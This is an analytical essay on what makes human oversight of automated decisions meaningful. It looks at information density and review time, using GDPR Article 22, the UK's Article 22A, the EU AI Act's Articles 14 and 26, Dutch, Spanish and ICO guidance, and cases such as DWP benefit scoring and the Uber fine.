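# How much an approver must see, and how long review must take, for human oversight of AI to be meaningful

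## What an approver does, and the two quantities most rules leave open

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person supervises the system and can change what it does or undo its effects. Public bodies and companies rely on it where software sorts benefit claims, scores loan applicants, reads medical scans or carries out long tasks on a computer. Many laws now require it for decisions that seriously affect someone's life, and they usually require it to be "meaningful" or "effective". Few state how much the supervisor must see or how long they must spend looking.

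Oversight can take place before a system goes into service, while it runs, or after its decisions have taken effect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU institutions' data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), concentrates on oversight while the system runs, because a person can then still step in before an output does harm. An approver oversees individual decisions at this stage. The system produces an output or proposes an action, which takes effect only if the approver consents.

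Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run such an arrangement since May 2022. People who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. A machine learning model scores each request for fraud risk, and DWP withholds payment on high-scoring requests until a caseworker decides. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the median delay at one day, compared with requests that go through automatically. Someone always has to wait while an approver reviews a case, which is a constant reason to keep review short.

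Someone who only watches a system has much less say than an approver. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can have towards an AI agent, which is software that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Two of these roles are the approver, who signs off consequential actions and supplies whatever the agent lacks, such as a password, and the observer, who can read the activity logs but whose only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down. An auditor can take a sample of old cases and spend a day on each, since no decision is waiting on the result, but by then a wrongly refused claimant has already gone without the money.

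### The conditions for meaningful review

Regulators and researchers largely agree that a meaningful review requires an approver with information about the case, time to consider it, the competence to judge it and the authority to say no. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), has a typical list. It illustrates a lack of authority with a prison officer who receives an algorithm's prediction that an inmate will reoffend but can change neither the prediction nor the parole decision that a judge bases on it. It illustrates competence with a medical diagnosis, which only a professional in the relevant specialty can dispute with knowledge of the facts. The AEPD also asks whether the organisation pressures its reviewers, e.g., by limiting how many decisions they may dispute.

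When these conditions aren't met, the likely result is token review, often called rubber-stamping, in which the approver says yes without weighing the case. The researcher Ben Wagner described it to a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) as somebody looking over the machine's decision for three to five seconds, after which the organisation can say that a human decided.

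*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful account of the conditions, starting from the claim that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It defines a person's oversight as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which a person lacks if the stop button is broken or the workplace routinely ignores objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion can prevent, as can a job so dull that the mind wanders. A person has fitting intentions if they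 want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected.

On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An approver who had no chance to learn what was wrong with a case therefore cannot fairly be blamed for approving it, even if their name is on the decision.

Sterz and colleagues list neither competence nor time as a condition. They leave out competence because it works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to gain the knowledge they need and to use their powers well. They treat time as an inhibitor. A few seconds may be too short for epistemic access, and if the option to override disappears fast enough, the approver also loses causal power. How much time is enough therefore depends on how much knowledge is "sufficient", a word the definition deliberately leaves vague because a factory robot and a university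 admissions tool have different requirements. They acknowledge that how much effectiveness a given context requires is an open question.

### What an inspector can check on paper

Authority and competence leave documents behind. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a task description that explicitly allows the operator to override the system, an up-to-date matrix of the skills each post requires, and mandatory training. An inspector can ask for all of these and read them in an afternoon. On time, the checklist has "realistic timeframes" and a maximum workload quota for each shift, with no figure for either. The interface should avoid overload, again without a measure. (The checklist does offer a number for later audits, where it suggests a sample of, e.g., 10% of decision logs.)

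There is a decent reason most rules don't set a review time in minutes, which is that the time needed depends on the judgment being made. As the EDPS points out, confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, goes a little further. It makes it a condition that the time available exceed the time a competent reviewer needs, and proposes comparing the two, but someone still has to find out how much time a competent reviewer needs.

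Documents can also mislead about how much authority an approver has. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different entitlement to help. Clerks could refuse the computer's choice, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show an override rate (the share of outputs they rejected or changed) of just under 1 in 100. Confidence in the system hardly explains this low rate, since 44% of the job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch reports that the clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

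### Information density and review time

Information density is the share of the material shown to the approver that is relevant to the decision. The term is descriptive and has no legal status. Review time is the time an approver spends on one decision, as a log or an observer records it.

One example of high density comes from software that reads figures from scanned financial documents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends giving the reviewer a "compact evidence packet" containing the extracted value, the exact passage it came from, its location in the document, the software's confidence, and the result of any consistency check. The original image remains available. A forty-page file with one wrong date on page 31 has low density, even though it contains everything the approver needs.

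The two quantities constrain each other. An approver who reads 240 words a minute gets through at most 240 × *t* words in *t* minutes. If a share *d* of the text bears on the decision, they take in about 240 × *t* × *d* relevant words. If *d* halves, they need twice the time to take in the same amount of relevant text. The AEPD makes a similar calculation for an employee who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. The employee would have to read 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, which the AEPD considers generally not feasible. The example is too extreme to show what reading rate would be feasible.

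Raising the density saves time, but someone or something has to choose what to leave out. If the system under review makes that choice, its mistake may be the omission itself, and the approver will see nothing wrong on the page. Missing information also does harm in ordinary administration. The National Audit Office found that DWP's computer systems do not let staff see everything the department holds about a claimant at once. DWP estimates that it overpaid £73 million in 2024-25 because it failed to count people's income from other benefits.

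Overseers of AI agents usually have too much to review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what an overseer would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces, all arriving faster than anyone can read. They criticize governance frameworks for specifying what overseers must be able to do while hardly addressing whether a person could do it at each decision point.

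Review time also tends to shrink when output grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed code review at a company with a "2x" mandate for its engineers. The share of code changes that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half of all changes. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures are only suggestive evidence of how closely people read.

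### Automation bias

Even an approver with the right material and enough time may accept a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI system's suggested rating on a standard scale. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, whatever their experience, even though the evidence against it was in the scan. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with a system that performs well, because it is then rational to pay attention to other things.

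DWP's system for benefit advances complicates the idea that approvers should see everything relevant. A fraud score is relevant to whether a payment is fraudulent, but the system's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the caseworker receives no risk rating. The caseworker also isn't told that the model made the referral, and DWP mixes in control cases to counter bias. The caseworker therefore has to judge the request without a pointer to the problem, which presumably takes longer. Outsiders cannot work out how long caseworkers have on average, because DWP withholds the scale on which it uses the model.

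### Two hundred cases in seven hours

A benefits officer might start the day with 200 claims that a system has flagged as overpaid. The system proposes suspending payment on each claim, and the officer must approve or reject each proposal. Over a seven-hour day, that leaves 126 seconds per claim if the officer takes no breaks and every page loads quickly.

At 240 words a minute, the officer can read about 500 words, or one page, in 126 seconds. Opening the case and recording the decision will take some of that time. The officer could still read a short summary of why the system flagged the claim, check that the name and reference number match, and compare the claimant's declared earnings with one other record, making sure both figures cover the same month. If the system has counted one wage twice, and the screen shows both entries, a careful officer might well catch the error.

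The officer cannot fully review the claim in 126 seconds. According to the British government's guide *If your Universal Credit is reviewed*, the review agent asks for identity documents and bank statements, and may also ask for evidence on housing costs, earnings, self-employment, savings, childcare, children, student finance and caring responsibilities. A telephone appointment follows. Reading a few months of bank statements would alone use up the 126 seconds. The officer also cannot question the claimant, and so will not learn, for example, that a suspicious deposit was a brother repaying a loan.

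The National Audit Office reports that agents on DWP's programme of full reviews completed an average of 1.07 cases a day in 2024-25, or about six and a half hours per case in a seven-hour day. The comparison with the imaginary officer is not quite fair, because those agents request the evidence and conduct the interview themselves, whereas the officer receives a finished file. Court clerks who check default judgments, which are rulings against a party who never answered the claim, are closer to the officer's situation. They typically spend about four minutes on a case, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), nearly twice what the officer has, and they work through a fixed set of requirements.

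In 126 seconds, an officer may be able to check whether two wage figures agree, but cannot determine whether a person is entitled to the money. DWP found something incorrect in only 20% of the claims it fully reviewed in 2024-25. If the officer's queue were similar, 160 of the 200 claims would be in order, and an officer who approved every proposal to stop payment would stop 160 proper payments in a day.

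### Why the answer matters in law

If those 126 seconds are too short for a meaningful review, the law may not treat the decision as one a human took. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a decision still counts as solely automated if the human's part is only a "token gesture". Guidance from the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre with its own data protection rules, likewise warns that reviewers who cannot review meaningfully may just accept the system's recommendation, which would make the decision "solely automated". A claimant could then invoke protections that the office believed it had avoided by employing the officer.

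An organisation may also have a duty to make oversight work, as under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. The missing numbers make it easier for the organisation to claim that it complies. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and that in hindsight any arrangement can pass for the best one possible. The benefits office could show an inspector the officer's job description, a training certificate and a screenshot of the override button, and the inspector would still not learn that the officer had 126 seconds for each claim.

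## Data protection law: regulators that require enough time but name no figure

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal consequences for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that an organisation may automate such decisions, for example on loan applications, only if a contract with the person requires it, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision was automated on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to look at it.

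The rules on "solely" automated decisions do not apply if a person takes a meaningful part before the decision takes effect. An organisation can therefore avoid them by employing an approver. Unless someone checks the review closely, this works even if the approver spends four seconds on each case rather than half an hour.

The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national data protection authorities, says in its guidelines on Article 22 that an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". The organisation must make sure that oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must be competent and consider all the data relevant to the decision. None of these requirements specifies how long a review must take. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the main passages in *Meaningful Human Intervention*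 (2025), a consultation draft of its own guidance.

The duty to consider all relevant data implies a minimum review time, though, because reading takes time. If a log shows that the reviewer closed a long file after forty seconds, they almost certainly didn't consider all of it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that they did, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. The benefits officer with 126 seconds per claim would probably fail on this ground alone.

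Courts have added little so far. The Dutch authority (AP) quotes two legal scholars who found precedents "scarce" in the EU's court and national courts. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt the algorithm's results uncritically. That ruling concerns what reviewers know about the system, so an organisation could comply with it and still give them far too many cases.

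Systems that only make recommendations are harder to classify. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using software that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the score. Where staff rely this heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS advises the organisation to assume that the system is operating on its own and to arrange oversight to match. It offers this as design advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

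### Which data, how much of it and in what order

The AP wrote its guidance for people who design or carry out human review. On its reading, "all relevant data" can include information the algorithm never had. A misplaced comma may make an ordinary amount look like fraud, but a person would quickly recognise the typing error. An address field may be blank because the person's home address is protected. In another example, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day.

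The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether such information matters. Showing them only the algorithm's inputs may therefore not be enough, even if they study every one. They may need to telephone the person concerned, which can take longer than the rest of the review. The AP doesn't want them to do this freely, because data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, and people may find further questions a burden.

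The AP is less definite about how much data to show the reviewer. Too little makes a good decision difficult, and too much overwhelms the reviewer. An algorithm may draw on hundreds or thousands of data points, more than anyone can grasp, and the AP says only that organisations must think carefully about which ones the reviewer should see.

The AP says more about context. A risk score of 0.5 means little to a reviewer who doesn't know what it is based on or how other people score. A sentence of explanation gives the reviewer more to read but raises the information density, because the number is hardly usable without it. A poor display lowers the information density. The AP gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988. The ship's screens did not show the aircraft's direction clearly, so the crew had to compare readings by hand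 and do the arithmetic in their heads, on scrap paper or on a calculator, which left them less time to judge the situation.

The order in which reviewers see information matters because people tend to hold on to what they see first. A reviewer who reads "potential fraudster" before the bank statements will see the statements differently from one who reads them first. Even alphabetical order can do harm. The AP notes that if an office sorts people by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer, presumably because reviewers reach the A's while they still have time and energy.

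One remedy is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, and then compare the two. The AP also suggests adding randomly chosen people to the queue, so that reviewers can't assume there was a reason to select everyone in it. Both measures give reviewers better information but add work, so reviewers will have less time for each case unless the office also assigns them fewer cases.

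### What the Dutch guidance says about time

The AP says in its draft that the less time a reviewer has for a decision, the less meaningful the review, but that there is "no ideal time unit, as this depends on the context". According to a footnote, for example, a decision with milder consequences may need less time. The AP also warns against daily quotas and commercial targets, and it gives organisations a list of questions to answer, such as how long reviewers usually have, how many cases they assess on an average day, and whether they must get through a minimum number. It sets no threshold at which any of these figures becomes unacceptable, and it stresses that the document is not a checklist.

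The draft's most extreme example comes from Ben Wagner, who described token review to the Canadian committee. Wagner wrote that people who moderate posts on a large social network after an algorithm has flagged them typically get a few seconds for each post, and he concluded that one could hardly call them decision makers. Few people would disagree at that speed, but it is harder to judge a reviewer who has two minutes, or ten, and the draft gives no example of that.

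The AP does describe how an organisation could find its own figure. It advises testing the system with reviewers before putting it into service, and considers it essential to measure how much time they need. Going through the process with them several times, with invented data if necessary, should give an estimate. The organisation can then record the results in its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR usually requires for systems of this kind. If the benefits office did this and found that its officers need nine minutes per claim, its own assessment would show that a schedule allowing 126 seconds is too short.

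This is the most useful part of the draft on review time, but it is only advice. The result also depends on how the office runs the test. The measured time will be short if the officers already hurry or have only easy cases.

The time a review needs also depends on what the reviewer knows and when they become involved. The AP points out that a reviewer who doesn't understand how the algorithm works would essentially have to redo the whole assessment. Training can therefore shorten a review without making it worse. Checking only a finished output tends to be less meaningful, because the decision has essentially already been made. The AP contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies several facts from which a person, such as a teacher, draws a conclusion. In the second case, the person's thinking is part of making the decision, and a log that records only how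 long the final approval took would leave out most of it.

### From the draft to the final guidance

The AP took comments until April 2025. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), its summary of the responses, reports requests for more legal interpretation, practical examples and clear definitions of the terms in Article 22. Several respondents asked what legal status the document would have. They also wanted organisations to explain why they had chosen the data shown to the reviewer, and noted that people tend to treat what they can see as all there is. Some thought meaningful intervention was impossible where nobody can explain the algorithm understandably.

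The summary contains no request for a minimum review time, although public bodies, companies, trade associations and academics all responded. Companies may not have wanted one, or most respondents may have agreed that the right time depends on the context.

The AP published the final guidance on 23 July 2025, again arranged under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says that time constraints and unclear systems can affect the outcome of a decision, but gives no limit for either. *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, a short summary by Digital Policy Alert, lists "manageable workloads" among the requirements, also without a figure. Its verbs, such as "mandates" and "requires", make the guidance sound stricter than the AP does. The AP presents the document as practical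 help, and the Dutch government's notice, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), describes it as examples and questions that assist organisations.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands, for making automated decisions about drivers with no human review. Uber's systems had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough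 about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). It is less clear how thorough a review would have satisfied the AP, because it found that the decisions were fully automated and so didn't have to judge the quality of any human contribution. If an Uber employee had clicked "confirm" on every suspension after ten seconds, the AP would have had to argue that the click was a token gesture, with no standard for review time to cite.

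### Britain's Article 22A

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU and has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Under the new Article 22A, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in making it. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, regards this as a clarification. Its guidance had long excluded token gestures and rubber stamps.

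The new wording puts the word "meaningful" into law but doesn't say how much involvement is enough. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, in a report on recruitment, treats involvement as meaningful if a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Involvement is not meaningful if the person applies the system's result without properly considering whether it was appropriate. A person who has all the necessary powers but doesn't use them seems to meet both descriptions.

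British employers have more freedom than Article 22 of the GDPR gives employers in the EU. According to the ICO, they can choose either to involve a person meaningfully or to automate the decision and apply the legal safeguards. Under the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), these safeguards include telling people about the decision, letting them make representations, and giving them human intervention and a way to contest the result. (Further conditions apply to especially sensitive data.) An employer who wrongly believes that a manager has reviewed an application may therefore offer the candidate none of these safeguards, and the candidate will have little reason to ask for them.

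### A glance at the "red" candidates

The ICO's main case study concerns an employer whose recruitment tool asks candidates questions and scores their answers. The hiring manager sees each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice looks at the green candidates first, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

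The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections and that these decisions are solely automated. Nothing in the example stops the manager from moving a red candidate to the next stage, and the answers are on the screen. But the manager never weighed those answers, and so had no basis for disagreeing with the score. If the tool had wrongly marked a good candidate red, the manager would have rejected that candidate too.

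For comparison, the ICO describes a recruiter whose involvement it counts as meaningful. The recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and responses, weighs the tool's recommendation, and can also consult other material such as CVs. The ICO doesn't give a time for either the glance or the full review, and it doesn't need to, because the two are so different. The amber candidates are harder to judge, and the ICO doesn't say whether the manager's involvement in their cases was meaningful. A manager who skims an amber candidate's answers for a minute could not tell from the case study whether that is enough.

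Managers glance because reading every answer can take hours. If each candidate's answers run to 1,200 words, a manager reading 240 words a minute needs five minutes per candidate. That adds up to more than eight hours for a hundred red candidates, all of whom the tool has already marked as unsuitable. The ICO acknowledges that employers use these tools to reduce human labour, but its requirement that involvement be meaningful for every candidate removes much of that saving.

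An average review time can hide very short reviews. If the manager has 200 applications and spends six minutes on each of 40 green candidates, two minutes on each of 60 amber candidates and five seconds on each of 100 red candidates, the average is about 110 seconds. That might look adequate, even though half the applicants got five seconds. The ICO likewise says that, within one application process, some candidates may get meaningful human involvement while others do not. An employer also cannot make up for the short reviews with the work that managers or psychologists put into designing the scoring model, because that work happens long before there are any particular candidates to consider.

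### The case for leaving the time open

Even within one hiring process, different rejections need different amounts of review time. A manager can confirm in ten seconds that an applicant for a driving job has no licence. Judging whether a cover letter shows leadership takes much longer, and the AP describes how awkward it can be for an interviewer who doubts a candidate's leadership to contradict an algorithm that has given the candidate a 9. If approvals counted only after a fixed minimum time, that minimum would be far too long for the licence or far too short for the letter. It would fit even worse if it also had to cover benefit claims and loans. The EDPS similarly favours more formal oversight procedures for high-risk processing and lighter ones where less is at stake. It also recommends that organisations re-evaluate their oversight procedures whenever they update the system, and a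 figure set in statute would be slow to change.

A fixed number might also make bad reviews harder to challenge. If the law required sixty seconds per candidate, the manager could open each red profile, answer an email, and press "reject" when the minute was up. The employer's records would then show compliant reviews, and the employer would probably plan its staffing on the assumption that sixty seconds is enough. Because Article 22A sets no minimum time, the ICO can disregard how long a review took and ask whether the manager considered the candidate's answers.

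I would be wrong to treat this second argument as settled by experience.

It is a prediction about how employers would behave. A legislature could require at least sixty seconds of review in addition to the existing duty, so that meeting the minimum would never be enough on its own.

### What employers have made of the open standard

The ICO's own findings are the best evidence against leaving "meaningful" undefined. Most of the employers it dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. They couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring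 candidates.

The ICO describes employers wrongly treating automated decisions as human-reviewed, which spares them the safeguards, but not the reverse. If the standard were merely difficult to apply, we would expect some employers to treat careful reviews as automated too. The ICO uses words such as "most" and "frequently" rather than percentages, so the size of the problem is uncertain. It does cite a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

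Employers and others at an ICO roundtable also found it hard to ensure and prove that human involvement was more than token. They discussed the need for clear guidance, much as the Dutch respondents had asked for definitions and examples.

A minimum review time might not have solved the problem in the case study. The manager already had a clear instruction to review every score and didn't follow it, most likely because there were too many candidates. A minimum would at least have made this visible, since five-second rejections are easy to find in a log. A workload cap, which limits how many reviews one person may do in a given period, would have addressed the cause more directly.

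Regulators could also keep the open standard and require each organisation to state its own figure. The AP already advises organisations to measure how long reviewers need, and an inspector could compare that measurement with the time reviewers get. The AP also suggests that organisations check whether reviewers use the time well through "mystery shopping", which means giving them misleading data or wrong outputs and seeing whether they notice. It cautions that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly, depending on how the organisation does it.

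Britain could still write such an obligation down. The ICO published its draft guidance on automated decisions for consultation on 31 March 2026, and says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described its guidance on the subject as "forthcoming". The code had not been published either, and Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it.

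## The EU AI Act: a duty to make oversight effective, and how it could be tested

An organisation can avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a person take a meaningful part in each one. By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk effectively, even where a person makes every final decision. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. Most of the article's duties fall on the provider, the company or authority that develops a system or markets it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as a benefits office, is the deployer.

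### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to build the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether from the system's intended use or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might design a screen that shows the source documents beside the system's proposal, and tell the deployer to check a sample of old cases every month.

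The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, they must be able:

- (a) to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for malfunctions;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly;
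- (d) to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene, or to stop the system in a safe state.

The original proposal was stricter about the first ability. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, report that the Commission wanted overseers to understand the system fully, while the European Parliament wanted only a sufficient understanding, since perhaps nobody can fully understand a partly autonomous system. The negotiators settled on "properly". The "safe state" in the last item was also a correction, because a patient could die if someone switches off the software that monitors their vital signs during an operation.

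Most of the information in this list concerns the system. An officer may know what a fraud score of 0.5 means and how often the software is wrong, but lack the bank statements that would show whether it is wrong about a particular claimant. Under the European guidelines on the GDPR, a reviewer should consider all the data relevant to the decision, but Article 14 has no explicit equivalent. The second ability, remaining aware of automation bias, is also a modest requirement. An officer can remain aware of the bias, and describe it correctly in a training quiz, but still accept a wrong suggestion.

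### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies a person by comparing a face in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

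Article 14 does not require an approver anywhere else. In a 2020 policy paper, the Commission suggested that an output might take effect only after a person had reviewed and validated it. Griesel and Matschak, who worked from the text provisionally agreed in early 2024, found that the legislators had not made this a general requirement and had also missed the chance to set rules on how often and how extensively people must be involved. A provider of a high-risk hiring tool could therefore comply with Article 14 without having a person approve every rejection, if other measures were proportionate to the risk.

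The biometric rule specifies how many people must check a match but not how long they must take, so two employees could each confirm one after comparing the photographs for three seconds. The benefit of the second person also depends on whether they notice what the first one missed. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if the same lookalikes deceive them both. The word "separately" suggests that the legislators wanted independent judgments, which are harder to get if the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict.

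### Who decides how long a review takes

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". Support could well include enough time, but the article doesn't specify this. Griesel and Matschak add that the law leaves open how many qualified people a deployer needs. Deployers also keep their "freedom to organise" their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, under the third paragraph as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*.

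The Act thus divides control over information density and review time between the provider and the deployer. The provider designs the screen, which largely determines the density. The deployer decides how many reviewers to employ and how many cases to give them, which determines the review time. A provider might design a detailed case view for someone with twenty minutes, and a benefits office might then give its officers 126 seconds. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise this division because the provider chooses the oversight measures without knowing the circumstances in which people will use them, and the Act doesn't oblige the two sides to cooperate. The provider can also fix the order in which reviewers see things. If its software always shows the AI's output first, the deployer can't easily have reviewers form their own opinion before seeing it.

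Under the existing text, a review time could become binding through the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures and which the deployer must follow. If the provider of a benefits system wrote that a reviewer needs at least nine minutes per claim, an office that allowed 126 seconds would arguably breach Article 26. The office might answer that it is free to organise its own staff. The provider also has little commercial reason to write such an instruction, because long reviews make a labour-saving product less attractive.

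Corrêa and colleagues accept that a law covering so many uses could not prescribe a specific time. They argue that it could at least have required "sufficient time" for review, given the system's features. They also want deployers to tell reviewers how long to take, in written protocols based on the state of the art in each field. The experience of data protection authorities suggests that the words "sufficient time" would not have produced a figure on their own, but an inspector would have had a clear reason to ask for one.

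No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices.

### The draft European standard

A technical standard could supply the figures that the Act leaves out. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, so providers would have a strong reason to follow a minimum review time set in one.

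The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, prEN 18229-1. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, still described it as the forthcoming standard on oversight. CEN and CENELEC have since split it up. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published Part 3 as a draft on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

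The latest published version of Part 3 is still that draft, but a final version could follow quickly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC had decided to publish six of their most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote, with the end of 2026 as the target.

The headings in DIN's table of contents for Part 3 go further than Article 14. They include "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict", "Testing for automation bias" and support for people who must interpret outputs. For biometric systems, the table lists clauses on preventing anyone from using an unreviewed output and on keeping reviewers independent of each other, which addresses the lookalike problem.

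The heading "Reaction timeframe" probably refers to how quickly someone must step in to prevent harm, which is what reaction time usually means. That would set an upper limit on a review without ensuring that it lasts long enough, so the clause probably doesn't supply the figure missing from the Act. The clause on overload may be closer to a workload cap. These two clauses and the one on automation bias tests each take up less than a page, and the draft is meant for every sector. It is therefore unlikely to contain a table of review times for different decisions, though it could require each provider to work out its own.

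### The Spanish guideline

In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor has published a practical guide that isn't legally binding (AESIA, 2025). It goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and applies it to two invented systems: an insulin pump whose software proposes doses, and a system that proposes how much financial aid a family should receive.

AESIA says the officials who award the aid should learn, in ordinary language, whether they are following the aid policy, how accurately the system has predicted which families fall into social exclusion, and whether it treats similar families alike. They should also get details of every prediction and decision. Technicians should get the same information in technical terms. This would tell the officials much more about the system than a score alone, but details of every prediction are a lot to read, and AESIA suggests no limit on how much to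 show one person.

The guide is less helpful on time. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, but acknowledges that the volume often makes this impossible. The guide offers no review time or workload cap to resolve this conflict. In its example, an official analyses families' applications one by one, but the guide doesn't give the number of families. It ends with a list of 32 documents that providers and deployers should prepare, from user manuals to a description of the stop mechanism, but none is a record of review times.

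AESIA wants the system to log both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. An inspector could calculate the override rate from this log.

### Checklists and performance tests

An inspector could use a checklist to decide whether oversight is effective. Langer and colleagues give three example items: the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust AI too much, the overseer has been adequately trained, and there is a stop button. All three come more or less directly from Article 14, and even a small company can afford to tick them off.

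Such a list is also hard to finish because, as Langer and colleagues point out, one could keep adding requirements at any level of detail, such as a maximum duration for oversight tasks. A longer list would still describe the arrangements for catching errors, without showing whether anyone catches them.

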